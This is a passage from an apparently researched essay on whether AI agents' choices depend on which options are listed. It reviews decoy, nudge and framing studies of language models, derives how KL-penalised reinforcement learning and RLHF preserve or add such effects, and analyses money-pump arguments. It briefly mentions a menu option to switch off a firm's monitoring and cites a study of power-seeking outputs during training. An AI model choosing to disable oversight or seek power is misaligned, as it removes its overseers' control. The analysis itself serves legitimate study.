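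The same group studied nudges in a game where players can pay to uncover information before choosing a basket, a task that an earlier preprint, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), describes as deciding how to decide. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) reports tests of defaults, suggestions, highlighted information and "optimal" nudges generated by a model of human choice. The language models responded far more strongly than people did, and the nudges could lower their payoffs as well as raise them. The models sometimes scored about as well as people. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* explains that they were often following the nudge, which worked well when it pointed to a good basket. In those cases, a customer who looked only at results would have missed the problem.

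Both studies vary how the options appear without changing the menu. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) does the same. Its dataset covers 140,000 trials in which twelve models chose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Each question followed a sentence about the purchase. Some sentences suggested a treat (the buyer wants an upgrade) and others a chore (the buyer is replacing something). The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the sentence suggested a treat.

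A good agent should respond to some of these sentences. A buyer who mentions an upgrade is telling the agent something about what they want, and Sun and colleagues suggest that models may be inferring the user's preferences. The method of payment is the cue that this explanation fits least well. Buying with a gift card instead of a current account gives little reason to want a better product, since the buyer keeps any unspent balance either way. The gift card still raised the premium choice rate by 36%, the smallest effect of the five cues they tried.

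They also found that the framing of earlier problems affects later choices. When they put eight other shopping problems before a neutral question, models chose the premium version 49% of the time if all eight were framed as chores and 74% if all eight were framed as treats. The earlier problems concerned different products and included no answers to copy. An agent working through a long list of purchases could face the same two options after many different sequences of earlier purchases.

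### Near-ties

The instability occurs mostly when the options are close. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open models each pair of portfolios twice, with the labels swapped, and counted how often a model picked the same letter both times, which meant that position had decided the choice.

- When one portfolio had a higher return and less risk, this never happened in 1,260 comparisons.
- When the higher return came with more risk, it happened 14% of the time.
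- When the model's own estimated preferences made the two equally good, it happened 42% of the time, ranging from 27% for Gemma 2 9B to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Part of this is arithmetic, because the same shift in log-odds is more likely to change the favourite when the two options start out close. But Sun and colleagues found that, in their open models, the shift itself was also smaller when the model had a clear preference without any cue. The effect was largest for products that are neither obvious treats nor obvious chores.

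PrefGraph concludes that GPT-4o mini's inconsistency is "structural rather than noise", because the model gave mixed answers on only 8% to 12% of menus when asked each question 20 times with random sampling on. That doesn't follow from these figures. Reversals occurred on only about 3% of three-action menus, so all of them could have been on menus where the model gave mixed answers.

Position and framing matter most in near-ties, but there is much less evidence about how far this holds for added options. Adding a label changed Jev's top answer more often on contested texts. Buchanan and Foster, however, don't break down the effect of option C by how close A and B were.

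### Coherence on pairs

The best-known evidence for the forecast is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues. They asked models of different sizes to choose between pairs of outcomes, then fitted numerical utilities to their answers. The utilities fitted the choices of more capable models better, and those models were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They concluded that coherent preferences emerge with scale.

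This method can't detect most menu effects, because all of its menus have two options. Contraction consistency compares a menu with a smaller menu inside it. No pair contains another pair, so any set of answers to pairwise questions satisfies the condition. Offered the cloud plans two at a time, the purchasing agent buys A over B and B over C. If it also buys A over C, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit its choices perfectly, so it would do very well on such a test even though it buys B when it sees all three.

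Pairwise questions can reveal circular choices, such as taking A over B, B over C and C over A. An agent that chooses this way must violate contraction consistency, because whichever plan it picks from all three, it rejects that plan in one of the pairs. Avoiding circular choices is necessary for menu-independence but not sufficient, so the trend that Mazeika and colleagues report gives the forecast only partial support.

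Buchanan and Foster's results show that a model can make consistent pairwise choices and still score low on menu independence. GPT-4o's pairwise choices contained no cycles, yet it scored 0.30 when they added a dominated option. From the smaller to the larger Qwen 3 model, the share of consistent chains rose from 95.7% to 98.3%, while the score for added options fell from 0.64 to 0.32. Between the two Llama models, the share rose from 99.4% to 100% and the score fell from 0.92 to 0.76. Pairwise tests alone would have suggested that the larger models were more coherent.

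Khan and colleagues tried to predict a model's choices on long menus from its answers to two-option questions, which should work if independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds. The predicted probability of the right answer was off by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. The tasks involved classification, so the result concerns the model's estimates rather than its preferences, but the inference from pairs to menus fails in the same way.

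Greater coherence on pairs could also come partly from decisiveness. If a larger model has the same values as a smaller one but picks its favourite 95% of the time instead of 65%, its answers will be easier to predict and will show fewer circular preferences by chance. Buchanan and Foster found that the larger Llama model's log-odds moved about four times as much as the smaller one's for the same difference in return, and the larger Qwen model's moved about twice as much. A separate analysis would have to determine how much of the trend in *Utility Engineering* comes from decisiveness.

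### Size, reasoning and training

On current evidence, menu effects don't reliably shrink as models get larger or reason for longer, and nobody has isolated the effect of training.

Decisiveness also complicates the comparison by size. A model that responds strongly to everything will show a large shift in log-odds even if option C barely changes how it values A and B. Buchanan and Foster estimate how many nats each model's log-odds move per percentage point of expected return, so we can convert the shifts into points of return. The table shows the converted shifts for the three families in which they tested two open models. These shifts are calculated from average scores and are lower bounds on the average shift.

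| Model | Shift when C is added (nats) | Nats per point of return | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.63 | 0.249 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |

In each pair, the larger model has the larger menu effect when measured in nats. In points of return, the larger Llama and Gemma models have the smaller effect, and the two Qwen models are about level. The last column is probably the better guide to how often a choice would change, because a decisive model has fewer near-ties on the same set of portfolios. But three pairs are too few to establish a trend, especially as the two Gemma models come from different generations. Wording also matters, since Gemma 4's score rose from 0.12 to 0.28 when Buchanan and Foster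 laid out the same portfolios more compactly.

Models' sensitivity to their surroundings shows no clear trend with size. Sun and colleagues found that the two largest of four Qwen 3 models responded less to cues than the two smallest, but Gemma 3 27B responded about three times as strongly as Gemma 3 4B. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash responded more than Qwen 3 32B. If these models are better at inferring what the user wants, greater capability could be making them more sensitive to cues.

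The evidence on reasoning is similar. Sun and colleagues found that switching on extended reasoning did not reduce the effect of the cues in any of the four Qwen models, and increased it in two. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their thinking before choosing, all four leaned more towards one position. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the lean grew from 0.17 to 2.63 nats. The lean also grew relative to how strongly the models responded to returns. However, Cherep reports that recent reasoning models are sometimes only as sensitive to nudges as humans are, though they achieve this inconsistently and with a lot of computation.

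Unlike those comparisons, PrefGraph's small test added an option to the menu. GPT-4o mini's choices fitted a single ranking in 43 of 50 cases when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 40 of 50 with a bare instruction. A difference of three cases could easily be due to chance.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of training is an older paper, *Instructed to Bias* (2023), which included a decoy test. It reported that cognitive biases emerge in models after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. This runs against the forecast that training will make choices independent of the menu, but instruction tuning is very different from reinforcement learning on long tasks. Jev's developer says it used reinforcement learning to make the model's decisions calibrated. Jev has menu effects, but without a version from before that training, we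 can't tell whether the training made them larger or smaller.

Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen attitudes to risk. Their first method focused on getting the odds right on two-option menus. When a dominated option was added, the trained models scored 0.59 and 0.36, down from 0.92 before training, but the training also made the model much more decisive. Measured in points of return, the shift fell from 4.2 to about 1.3 and 2.1.

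A second method also penalised the model whenever adding C changed the odds between A and B. Its scores were 0.80 and 0.95, which correspond to shifts of about 0.6 and 0.1 points of return. So developers can make a model nearly menu-independent on one kind of menu if they train it specifically for that. The training was supervised, with known target odds, and the model was tested on new portfolios in the same format. Reinforcement learning on long tasks normally rewards the outcome and sets no target for the odds on any one menu.

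None of these studies directly tests the forecast's second claim. That would require adding options to one model's menus before and after that kind of training, then comparing the shifts in both nats and value. The tests that changed the set of options also used older models than those now in use. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, among the newest general-purpose models in any of the studies, were given only shuffled lists.

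## What reinforcement learning rewards and what it leaves alone

Without a direct test, the forecast's claim about reinforcement learning rests mostly on an argument about what such training rewards. The argument works well for choices with large consequences, but it is much weaker for choices between nearly equal options and for menus that never appear in training. When the reward comes from people who show menu effects themselves, the same argument can imply that training encourages those effects.

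### The argument from values

In reinforcement learning, a model takes actions and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. The model's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and its situation at each decision is the state. The value Q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the model can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally afterwards. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest value.

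Suppose cloud plans A, B and C are worth 5, 4 and 3 to the firm. An optimal agent buys A. If the supplier withdraws C, the values of A and B don't change, so the agent still buys A. Removing a plan that wasn't the best can't change which plan is best, so an agent that always buys the most valuable plan satisfies contraction consistency. The purchasing agent, which buys A from the short menu and B from the long one, gets 1 less than it could every time it buys B, so training should remove the switch.

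This argument assumes that the menu doesn't affect the values, that the agent can observe everything relevant about its state, and that training reaches the optimum.

The menu affects the values if, for example, the firm penalizes the agent for buying the most expensive plan available. It can also affect them indirectly, because Q includes the reward from later choices. Suppose the agent's best option today is to wait, because plan C will be discounted next week. If the supplier withdraws C for good, the agent no longer has a reason to wait and buys A. Removing C changed today's choice even though the agent wasn't choosing C today, so its choices break contraction consistency, although both were optimal.

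If the agent can't observe everything relevant, the menu may carry information, as it did for the diner who saw snails on offer, and an optimal policy will use it. Even when the menu carries no information, the argument applies only to a policy that has reached the highest possible reward. Training usually stops before that point, and many training methods are designed to do something other than maximize reward.

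### How a menu effect survives a penalty for change

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model departs from its reference policy, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty helps to keep the model's output sensible and discourages it from exploiting flaws in the reward. Its usual form is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. Training then maximizes

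expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π is the new policy and π_ref is the reference policy.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for a single choice. Write R(y) for the reward of option y. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

where λ is the same for every option and makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for π(y) gives

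π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the total of the numerators. The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

To see what happens to a menu effect, divide the probability of A by the probability of B and take the logarithm. Z cancels, which leaves

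L = L_ref + (R(A) − R(B)) / β

where L and L_ref are the log-odds of A over B before and after adding the effect of reward: L_ref belongs to the reference policy and L to the trained one. If the rewards of A and B don't depend on the menu, training adds the same amount to the log-odds on every menu. A decoy that shifts the reference policy's log-odds by 1 nat therefore shifts the trained model's log-odds by exactly 1 nat, however large the reward or small the penalty.

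The decoy's effect on choices depends on the difference in reward between A and B. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between A and B without a decoy, and that adding a decoy resembling A raises the log-odds of A over B by 1 nat. Let β be 0.1, and let B earn more reward than A. The table shows how often the trained model picks A when it picks one of the two.

| Reward gap in favour of B | A's share without the decoy | A's share with the decoy | Menu effect |
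|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 1 nat |
| 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 1 nat |
| 0.3 | 5% | 12% | 1 nat |
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.012% | 1 nat |

When the reward gap is 1, the decoy's effect is too small to notice by counting choices, but at a gap of 0.1 the decoy still nearly doubles how often the model picks the worse plan. A reward gap equal to β shifts the log-odds in favour of the better plan by 1 nat, so a 1-nat menu effect can change which plan an otherwise even-handed model favours only when the gap is smaller than β. A weaker penalty, meaning a smaller β, narrows that range.

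This supports the weakest version of the forecast, that menu effects that reduce reward will vanish, at least where the reduction is large compared with β. It contradicts the stronger version, that all measurable effects will vanish, because a tester who measures log-odds would find the full one-nat effect at every gap in the table. More training wouldn't remove these effects. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from a fixed target distribution. The formula above gives that target, which includes the menu effect.

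The same result holds for a series of decisions. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formula for each step, with the optimal value Q(s, a) in place of the immediate reward. This Q also counts future penalties, so a menu is worth less if the reference policy tends to choose badly on it. In a final choice between B, worth 1, and A, worth 0, with β still at 0.1, the menu is worth about 0.93 without the decoy and 0.87 with it, because moving further from the reference policy incurs a larger penalty. The agent therefore has a small incentive to avoid the menu with the decoy, but the decoy still has its full effect on the agent's log-odds on that menu.

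### Why long tasks punish some errors heavily

Menu effects matter least when reward gaps are large, and long tasks can create very large gaps. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making a menu-driven error that ruins the task. If the errors are independent, it finishes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 1,000-step task, the probability is about 0.004%. To finish half of its 1,000-step tasks, its chance of such an error would have to be about 0.07% per step or lower.

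Avoiding one such error preserves the reward the agent could expect from the rest of the task. If it would have succeeded 90% of the time and the reward for success is 1, the gap in expected reward is 0.9. With β at 0.1, that gap adds 9 nats in favour of the right choice, far more than a decoy effect of 1 nat.

But training can reduce the harm from these errors without making the agent's choices menu-independent. For example, the agent could learn to check its purchases and cancel the bad ones. If it catches nine errors in ten, the fatal error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Its initial choices are still as sensitive to decoys as before. It could also learn to avoid menus that tend to mislead it.

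Very long tasks may provide too little reward to learn from. An agent that succeeds 0.004% of the time gains almost nothing by avoiding one error, since it will almost certainly make another. If the only reward is for finishing, a batch of eight attempts has about a 0.03% chance of containing a success. So training on long tasks strongly discourages consequential errors only when the agent is already fairly reliable. With a less reliable agent, developers would have to start with shorter tasks or reward partial progress.

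The calculation also covers only errors that affect whether the agent finishes the task. An agent that switches 1,000 times between two equally good plans, depending on which other plans are listed, finishes the task as often as one that never switches.

### Why near-ties barely change

Some training recipes have no penalty for leaving the reference policy. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), for example, sets β to zero in its main runs on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The optimal policy then always picks the option with the highest reward, but training may take a long time to reach that policy if the options are nearly tied.

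Let p be the probability of choosing A from a menu of A and B. The expected reward is pR(A) + (1 − p)R(B). If training changes the log-odds slightly, the expected reward changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × (R(A) − R(B))

The gradient that training follows is proportional to the reward gap, so from the same starting point, a gap of 0.01 produces a gradient one hundredth as large as a gap of 1 does. When the rewards are equal, the gradient is zero.

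The model from before picks A 50% of the time without the decoy and 73% with it. Suppose training follows this gradient exactly and separately on each menu. With a gap of 1 in favour of B, enough training reduces A's share to about 1% on both menus and shrinks the menu effect from 1 nat to about 0.05. So without a penalty, even the shift in log-odds can largely disappear when the gap is large. With a gap of 0.01, the same amount of training reduces A's share from 50% to 44% without the decoy and from 73% to 69% with it, and the menu effect stays at about 1 nat.

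Real training has to estimate the gradient from noisy results, which makes near-ties even harder to learn. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, if an agent succeeds about half the time, detecting a one-percentage-point difference between two options takes roughly 39,000 attempts with each. Detecting a ten-point difference takes about 390. Training can pool experience from similar menus instead of testing each pair separately, but small differences still provide very little signal.

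Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, can sometimes amplify that signal. It samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one by the difference between its reward and the group's average. In its original form, it then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the rewards contain no noise, a gap of 0.01 therefore affects training as much as a gap of 1. This helps much less on long tasks, because most of the variation in reward comes from other steps, so a small gap remains small after the division.

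GRPO also gets no signal from a group in which every answer earns the same reward. If a model picks the same option 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight answers will contain only that option. Training could therefore be slow to correct a menu effect that makes a bad choice nearly certain, even if another option would earn much more reward. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar explanation for its finding that GRPO changed models less when earlier training had already made their answers confident.

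### Menus that training never includes

Training rewards what the agent does on the menus it meets. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) makes this exact for training with a KL penalty of weight β. A policy's shortfall from the best achievable result equals β times the expected sum of its KL divergences from the optimal policy over the states it visits. A menu that never comes up adds nothing to this sum, so a policy with no shortfall could still choose anything from that menu.

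The same weights produce a model's choices on every menu, so training on some menus changes what it does on others. To measure how far preferences spread in this way, Liu and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer survey questions as one of two groups would, such as Democrats or Republicans, and varied the mix of the two groups' answers. They then tested the models on questions from the same survey that were left out of training. On these questions, the models' answers moved in the same direction as on the training questions, but by less, and stopped moving when the mix became very one-sided. These were opinion questions rather than menu tests, and the new questions were similar in kind to the old ones, so the result is weak evidence about how a model would choose from a different kind of menu, such as one with an option to switch off the firm's monitoring.

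Variety in training could make an agent's choices more independent of the menu. If the agent sees plans A and B alongside hundreds of different third options, and B is always better than A, then ignoring the third option when comparing them is a simple rule that fits every case. If A and B always appear with the same other options, that rule earns the same reward as a habit tied to one menu. Long agent tasks may well provide the variety, but the agent has some control over which menus it sees. Once it has learned to avoid a confusing menu, it gets little further training on that menu.

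### How human feedback can add menu effects

So far we have assumed that the reward for each option doesn't depend on the menu. That is reasonable if a program checks whether the task succeeded. It is less safe in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores.

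Suppose people rate an agent's advice about cloud plans, and the decoy, plan C, affects their ratings. They prefer advice to buy B over advice to buy A half the time when the prompt lists only A and B, and 60% of the time when it also lists C. An accurate reward model would learn a gap between the two recommendations of zero on the first menu and ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, on the second. Suppose also that training uses these scores directly, and that the reference policy recommends A and B equally often on both menus. With β at 0.1, adding C would then raise the trained model's log-odds of recommending B by 4.1 nats, from a 50% chance to 98%. With β at 1, the model would match the raters' 60%. A weaker penalty therefore enlarges a menu effect in the reward but doesn't change the size of one in the reference policy.

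Raters' judgments probably depend on context. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review decades of research in which people form preferences on the spot, influenced by wording, order and irrelevant alternatives. When they analyzed two human-feedback datasets, dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result doesn't isolate menu effects. They also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, so the problem is again worst for close comparisons.

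Developers may not notice when such effects get into the reward. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and the participants failed to detect 91% of the swaps. Wu also found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels used to train reward models halved the reward signal but hardly changed the models' accuracy on the standard pairwise test.

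Using language models as raters doesn't avoid the problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed decoy effects when choosing between job candidates, and *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* also reports some evidence of an effect from "phantom" decoys, which are options shown to the model that it can't choose. Scoring responses one at a time removes the other responses from view. In *The Comparative Trap* (2024), a model judging deliberately misleading examples scored 52% when it rated each response alone and 36% when it compared pairs. But if the menu is part of the prompt, C would still be listed beside A and B even when each response is rated separately.

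Some training deliberately rewards human quirks. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes rewarding a model for predicting the proportion of people who will choose each gamble. The same method applied to menus with decoys would reward the model for predicting the decoy effect.

### What happens when the reward model assumes IIA

Another problem is that reward models usually assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because they give each response a fixed score and predict choices by Luce's rule. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) points out that people's choices between texts can't satisfy IIA, because two texts may say nearly the same thing. Adding "feline" to a list of "dog" and "cat" splits the cat lovers between two words but doesn't split the dog lovers, just as adding a second cheap car splits the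 buyers of the first.

The IIA assumption does little harm when raters compare two responses at a time, which is the most common method. With longer lists, it can reverse what the reward model learns. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and every list contains two responses of the popular kind and one of the other. The people who prefer the popular kind split their votes evenly between its two responses, so the three responses get 30%, 30% and 40%. The reward model then scores the less popular kind higher by ln(4/3), or 0.29. If each list had one response of each kind, it would score the popular kind higher by ln(3/2), or 0.41.

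Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this for two kinds of response. On lists that contain both, the reward model gives the popular kind a higher score only if the rate at which people choose it exceeds its average share of the list. If the model being trained writes the popular kind 80% of the time, that kind makes up about 66% of the responses on lists of four that contain both. If only 60% of people prefer the popular kind, it gets the lower score, and with enough data the trained model almost never produces it. On lists of two that contain both kinds, each kind's share is always half, so the one most people prefer gets the higher score.

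They confirmed this with a small reward model and a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 acted as the raters and chose longer, more informative answers, also written by GPT-4, about 70% of the time. The reward model predicted the preferred answer on about 70% of test pairs when each list had one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, but its accuracy fell below 50% when each list had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Their reported results come from a single prompt, though they say that others gave similar results.

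Even two-option comparisons can lead a model to favor the less popular idea under inclusive learning, a less common method that treats the language model's own log-probability for a text as that text's reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea the model can phrase in ten ways, and 40% prefer one it can phrase in a hundred. The method matches the 60–40 split between any two individual phrasings, so the hundred phrasings together outweigh the ten, and the model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time.

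These failures give the trained model the wrong preferences, but they don't make its preferences depend on the menu. The reward model still gives each response one score, whatever list it came from. A model trained on those scores could pass a menu test even if its ranking reflected which responses happened to appear together in training. Xu and colleagues suggest breaking long lists into pairs, but warn that this may have its own flaws. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tests changes to the interface raters use and the question they answer. Changing the question helped only in some settings.

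### Evidence from actual training

*Instructed to Bias* includes a decoy experiment that compared pretrained models with versions that had further training. The results are more mixed than the paper's general conclusion that such training strengthens biases. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often models chose an option when the menu included a decoy resembling it.

| Model | Decoy resembling the expensive option | Decoy resembling the cheap option |
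|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (pretrained) | −15 | −17 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction-tuned | −13 | −8 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction-tuned with RLHF | −2 | +8 |
| T5 (pretrained) | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5, instruction-tuned | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral (pretrained) | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | +24 | −3 |

The paper counts a positive number as more bias because decoys usually attract people to the option they resemble. But a fall of 15 points violates menu-independence as much as a rise of 15. Judged by size alone, the menu effects shrank with further training in the GPT-3 family, grew in T5, and grew in Mistral for one kind of decoy. These figures are averages, so shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out, and the experiment measured the pretrained models' answers differently from the other models'. The experiment can't settle whether RLHF helped, and none of these models was trained on long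 tasks.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) also supports the idea that a model's starting point matters. It trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each model's instruction data, with three random seeds per combination. Across 32 cognitive biases, models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. This training was supervised, so the result shows that habits from pretraining can last through later training, but not that they last through reinforcement learning.

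Liu and colleagues did include reinforcement learning. They gave copies of a Llama model different political leanings, then tried to remove the leanings with further training. Supervised training on a balanced mix of answers brought every copy back to neutral. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and measures change against a reference model, left the copies close to where they started when the mix was balanced. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mix restored neutrality. These results agree with the derivation for a KL penalty, in which the reference policy's log-odds carry over into the trained model. They also fit the weak signal that GRPO gets from a model whose answers already agree.

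Economists could test a model's consistency before and after training, but they would have to choose the tests carefully. In an experiment described in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. Its average consistency score was above 0.997, where 1 means a single set of preferences could explain every choice. But GPT-3.5 also showed decoy effects in the hiring experiment, so a high score on budgets doesn't rule them out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found no study that had run such tests directly on models trained with the newer, looser alternatives to standard reward modelling.

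Researchers could test the forecast directly with public models. *Coopshift* (2026) tracked cooperation in games across seven checkpoints of one model, from pretraining through successive rounds of reinforcement learning on human preferences, instructions, mathematics, programming and software repair. Researchers could add decoys to a set of menus and measure how much the model's choices shift at each checkpoint. They would need the intermediate checkpoints because training effects can reverse. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), outputs that suggested power-seeking became more common early in a model's reinforcement learning, but by the end were less common than before it began. The software-repair stage in *Coopshift* also falls short of the training the forecast describes, because it rewards a proposed repair for resembling a reference solution, not for the results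 of a long series of choices.

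## What exploitation and economic competition would remove

Training may leave an agent with menu effects that cost its customers money. The forecast's third claim is that competition will remove these effects, because agents that lose money this way will lose business to agents that don't. The claim developed from an older argument that inconsistent choices expose an agent to avoidable losses.

### The argument from avoidable losses

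Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates the argument with pizza. Someone prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They are about to get a mushroom slice, and pay a penny to have pineapple instead. Then they accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, which leaves them with the slice they started with and one penny less. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to where it started minus a payment.

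The loss can happen without anyone planning it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another for three apples. She ends up with one orange and five apples, three fewer apples than she started with, because she valued an orange at four apples when buying and at only two or three when selling.

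The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), turned this into a prediction about AI. Adversaries can make money by exploiting an agent's irrationalities, so economic competition pushes agents towards rational behaviour, and evolution does the same to species. But Omohundro pointed out that both pressures act only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. He expected an AI that could redesign itself to go further, looking for every possible weakness and removing each one unless doing so took too many resources.

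Writers on AI safety often argue as if a theorem showed that advanced agents will maximize expected utility. They reason that an agent that doesn't is liable to follow a strategy that another available strategy beats, and that advanced agents won't do that. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem shows this. Some theorems derive expected-utility maximization from axioms, but someone still has to show that breaking each axiom leaves an agent worse off. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, concludes that nobody has shown this for continuity, one of the four standard axioms. The closest case is an agent that pays a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which is odd but isn't a guaranteed loss.

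Menu-independence isn't one of the four axioms, which are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Under the independence axiom, someone who prefers X to Y should also prefer a lottery between X and Z to the same lottery between Y and Z (Gustafsson 2020, *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*). Z is a possible prize in both lotteries, not a third option on the menu. All four axioms constrain how an agent compares options two at a time, so they can't rule out menu effects, just as tests on pairs can't. Ruling out menu effects requires a separate money pump.

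### A money pump for menu effects

The purchasing agent picks plan A from {A, B} but plan B from {A, B, C}. Suppose the firm currently has plan B.

1. A trader offers to swap B for A for $1. With only A and B to choose from, the agent pays.
2. The trader puts plan C on offer as well, and offers to swap A back to B for another $1. With three plans to choose from, the agent pays again.
3. The trader withdraws C. The firm has plan B, as it did at the start, and is $2 poorer. The trader can now repeat the first offer.

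The pump works only if the agent prefers A by more than $1 on the short menu and B by more than $1 on the long one. Gustafsson's later *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another will give up at least some small amount to get it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't cover an agent that is indifferent between the plans and lets C break the tie. Such an agent won't pay to switch, so the trader gets nothing from it. The pump therefore threatens agents whose strict preferences change with the menu, in violation of Option Set Independence, but not every agent whose choices change with the menu.

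The trader also has to control the menu. If anyone can buy A, B or C on the open market at any time, the agent always faces the long menu and keeps B. Even a trader who is the only supplier of C may have rivals who can swap A for B. If the agent will pay $1 for a swap, a rival can offer one for 50 cents, and competition would drive the price down towards the cost of changing plans. The firm would still lose that cost on every round, but the traders would make little profit.

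If an agent responds only to options it can choose, the trader must be willing to supply C when the agent asks for it. Otherwise the agent is still choosing from {A, B} and will stay with A. If an agent also responds to options it can see but not take, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may do when they choose between job candidates, the trader could pump it by listing C as sold out.

Exploitation also requires that the agent learn nothing lasting from C. If the waiter told Luce and Raiffa's diner that the snails had run out, the diner would still believe the kitchen is good and still want steak. A trader could therefore charge him for switching to steak but not for switching back. The same is true of an agent that learns from C that B is good value.

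An observer could easily mistake such an agent for one that a trader can exploit as a money pump. *Intransitive Choices* (1996) proves that if an agent's beliefs about the quality of its options depend even very slightly on the menu, its choices will appear cyclical under any practicable description of the situation. But a trader who sees this cycle may be unable to profit from it. If the trader chooses the menu, the menu is no longer evidence of quality, and an agent that realizes this will stop responding to it.

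### Foresight and resolute choice

The pump also relies on the agent treating each offer as if it were the last. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats this as a serious flaw in the usual version of the argument. If the trader knows what is coming and the agent doesn't, the agent's loss may show only that it knew less. A convincing money pump has to work on an agent that knows the whole series of offers in advance.

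A purchasing agent that knows the series of swaps in advance can reason backwards from the end. Once it has A and sees C, it will pay to go back to B. Accepting the first swap would therefore leave it with B and $2 less, so it refuses and keeps B for free. It would still buy A if it met {A, B} as a separate purchase, so foresight prevents the loss but doesn't remove the menu effect.

A cleverer trader can use an agent's foresight to exploit it. In Gustafsson's example, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and already has A. The trader first asks for a small payment to end the negotiation and let the agent keep A. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer to swap A for B, and if it refuses again, to swap A for C. The agent knows that it would accept C at the last stage, so it would accept B at the stage before to avoid ending up with C. At the first stage, it therefore expects to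 end up with B unless it pays. It prefers paying to keep A, so it pays, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

A menu effect can create the same sort of trap. Suppose a supplier sells plans in two stages. The purchasing agent first accepts or rejects C, and if it rejects C, it chooses between A and B. Looking at all three plans, the agent wants B, but it can foresee that once C is gone it will choose A. *Rational choice* proves that a foresighted agent in this position would rather have someone commit it to B than make the second choice itself. If the preference is strong enough, the agent will pay for the commitment, even though B will be available at the second stage at no extra charge.

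The purchasing agent therefore fails the standard that paper sets for a series of decisions, because the series could leave it with A, which it wouldn't have chosen from all three plans. The standard does allow some milder violations of contraction consistency. Suppose an agent accepts only B from {A, B}, but would accept any of the three from {A, B, C}. This breaks contraction consistency, because A is acceptable on the long menu and not on the short one. But any sequence that starts with all three plans leaves the agent with one it would have accepted at the start. If agents were shaped only by losses like the purchasing agent's, menu effects could survive among options they would accept from the full menu.

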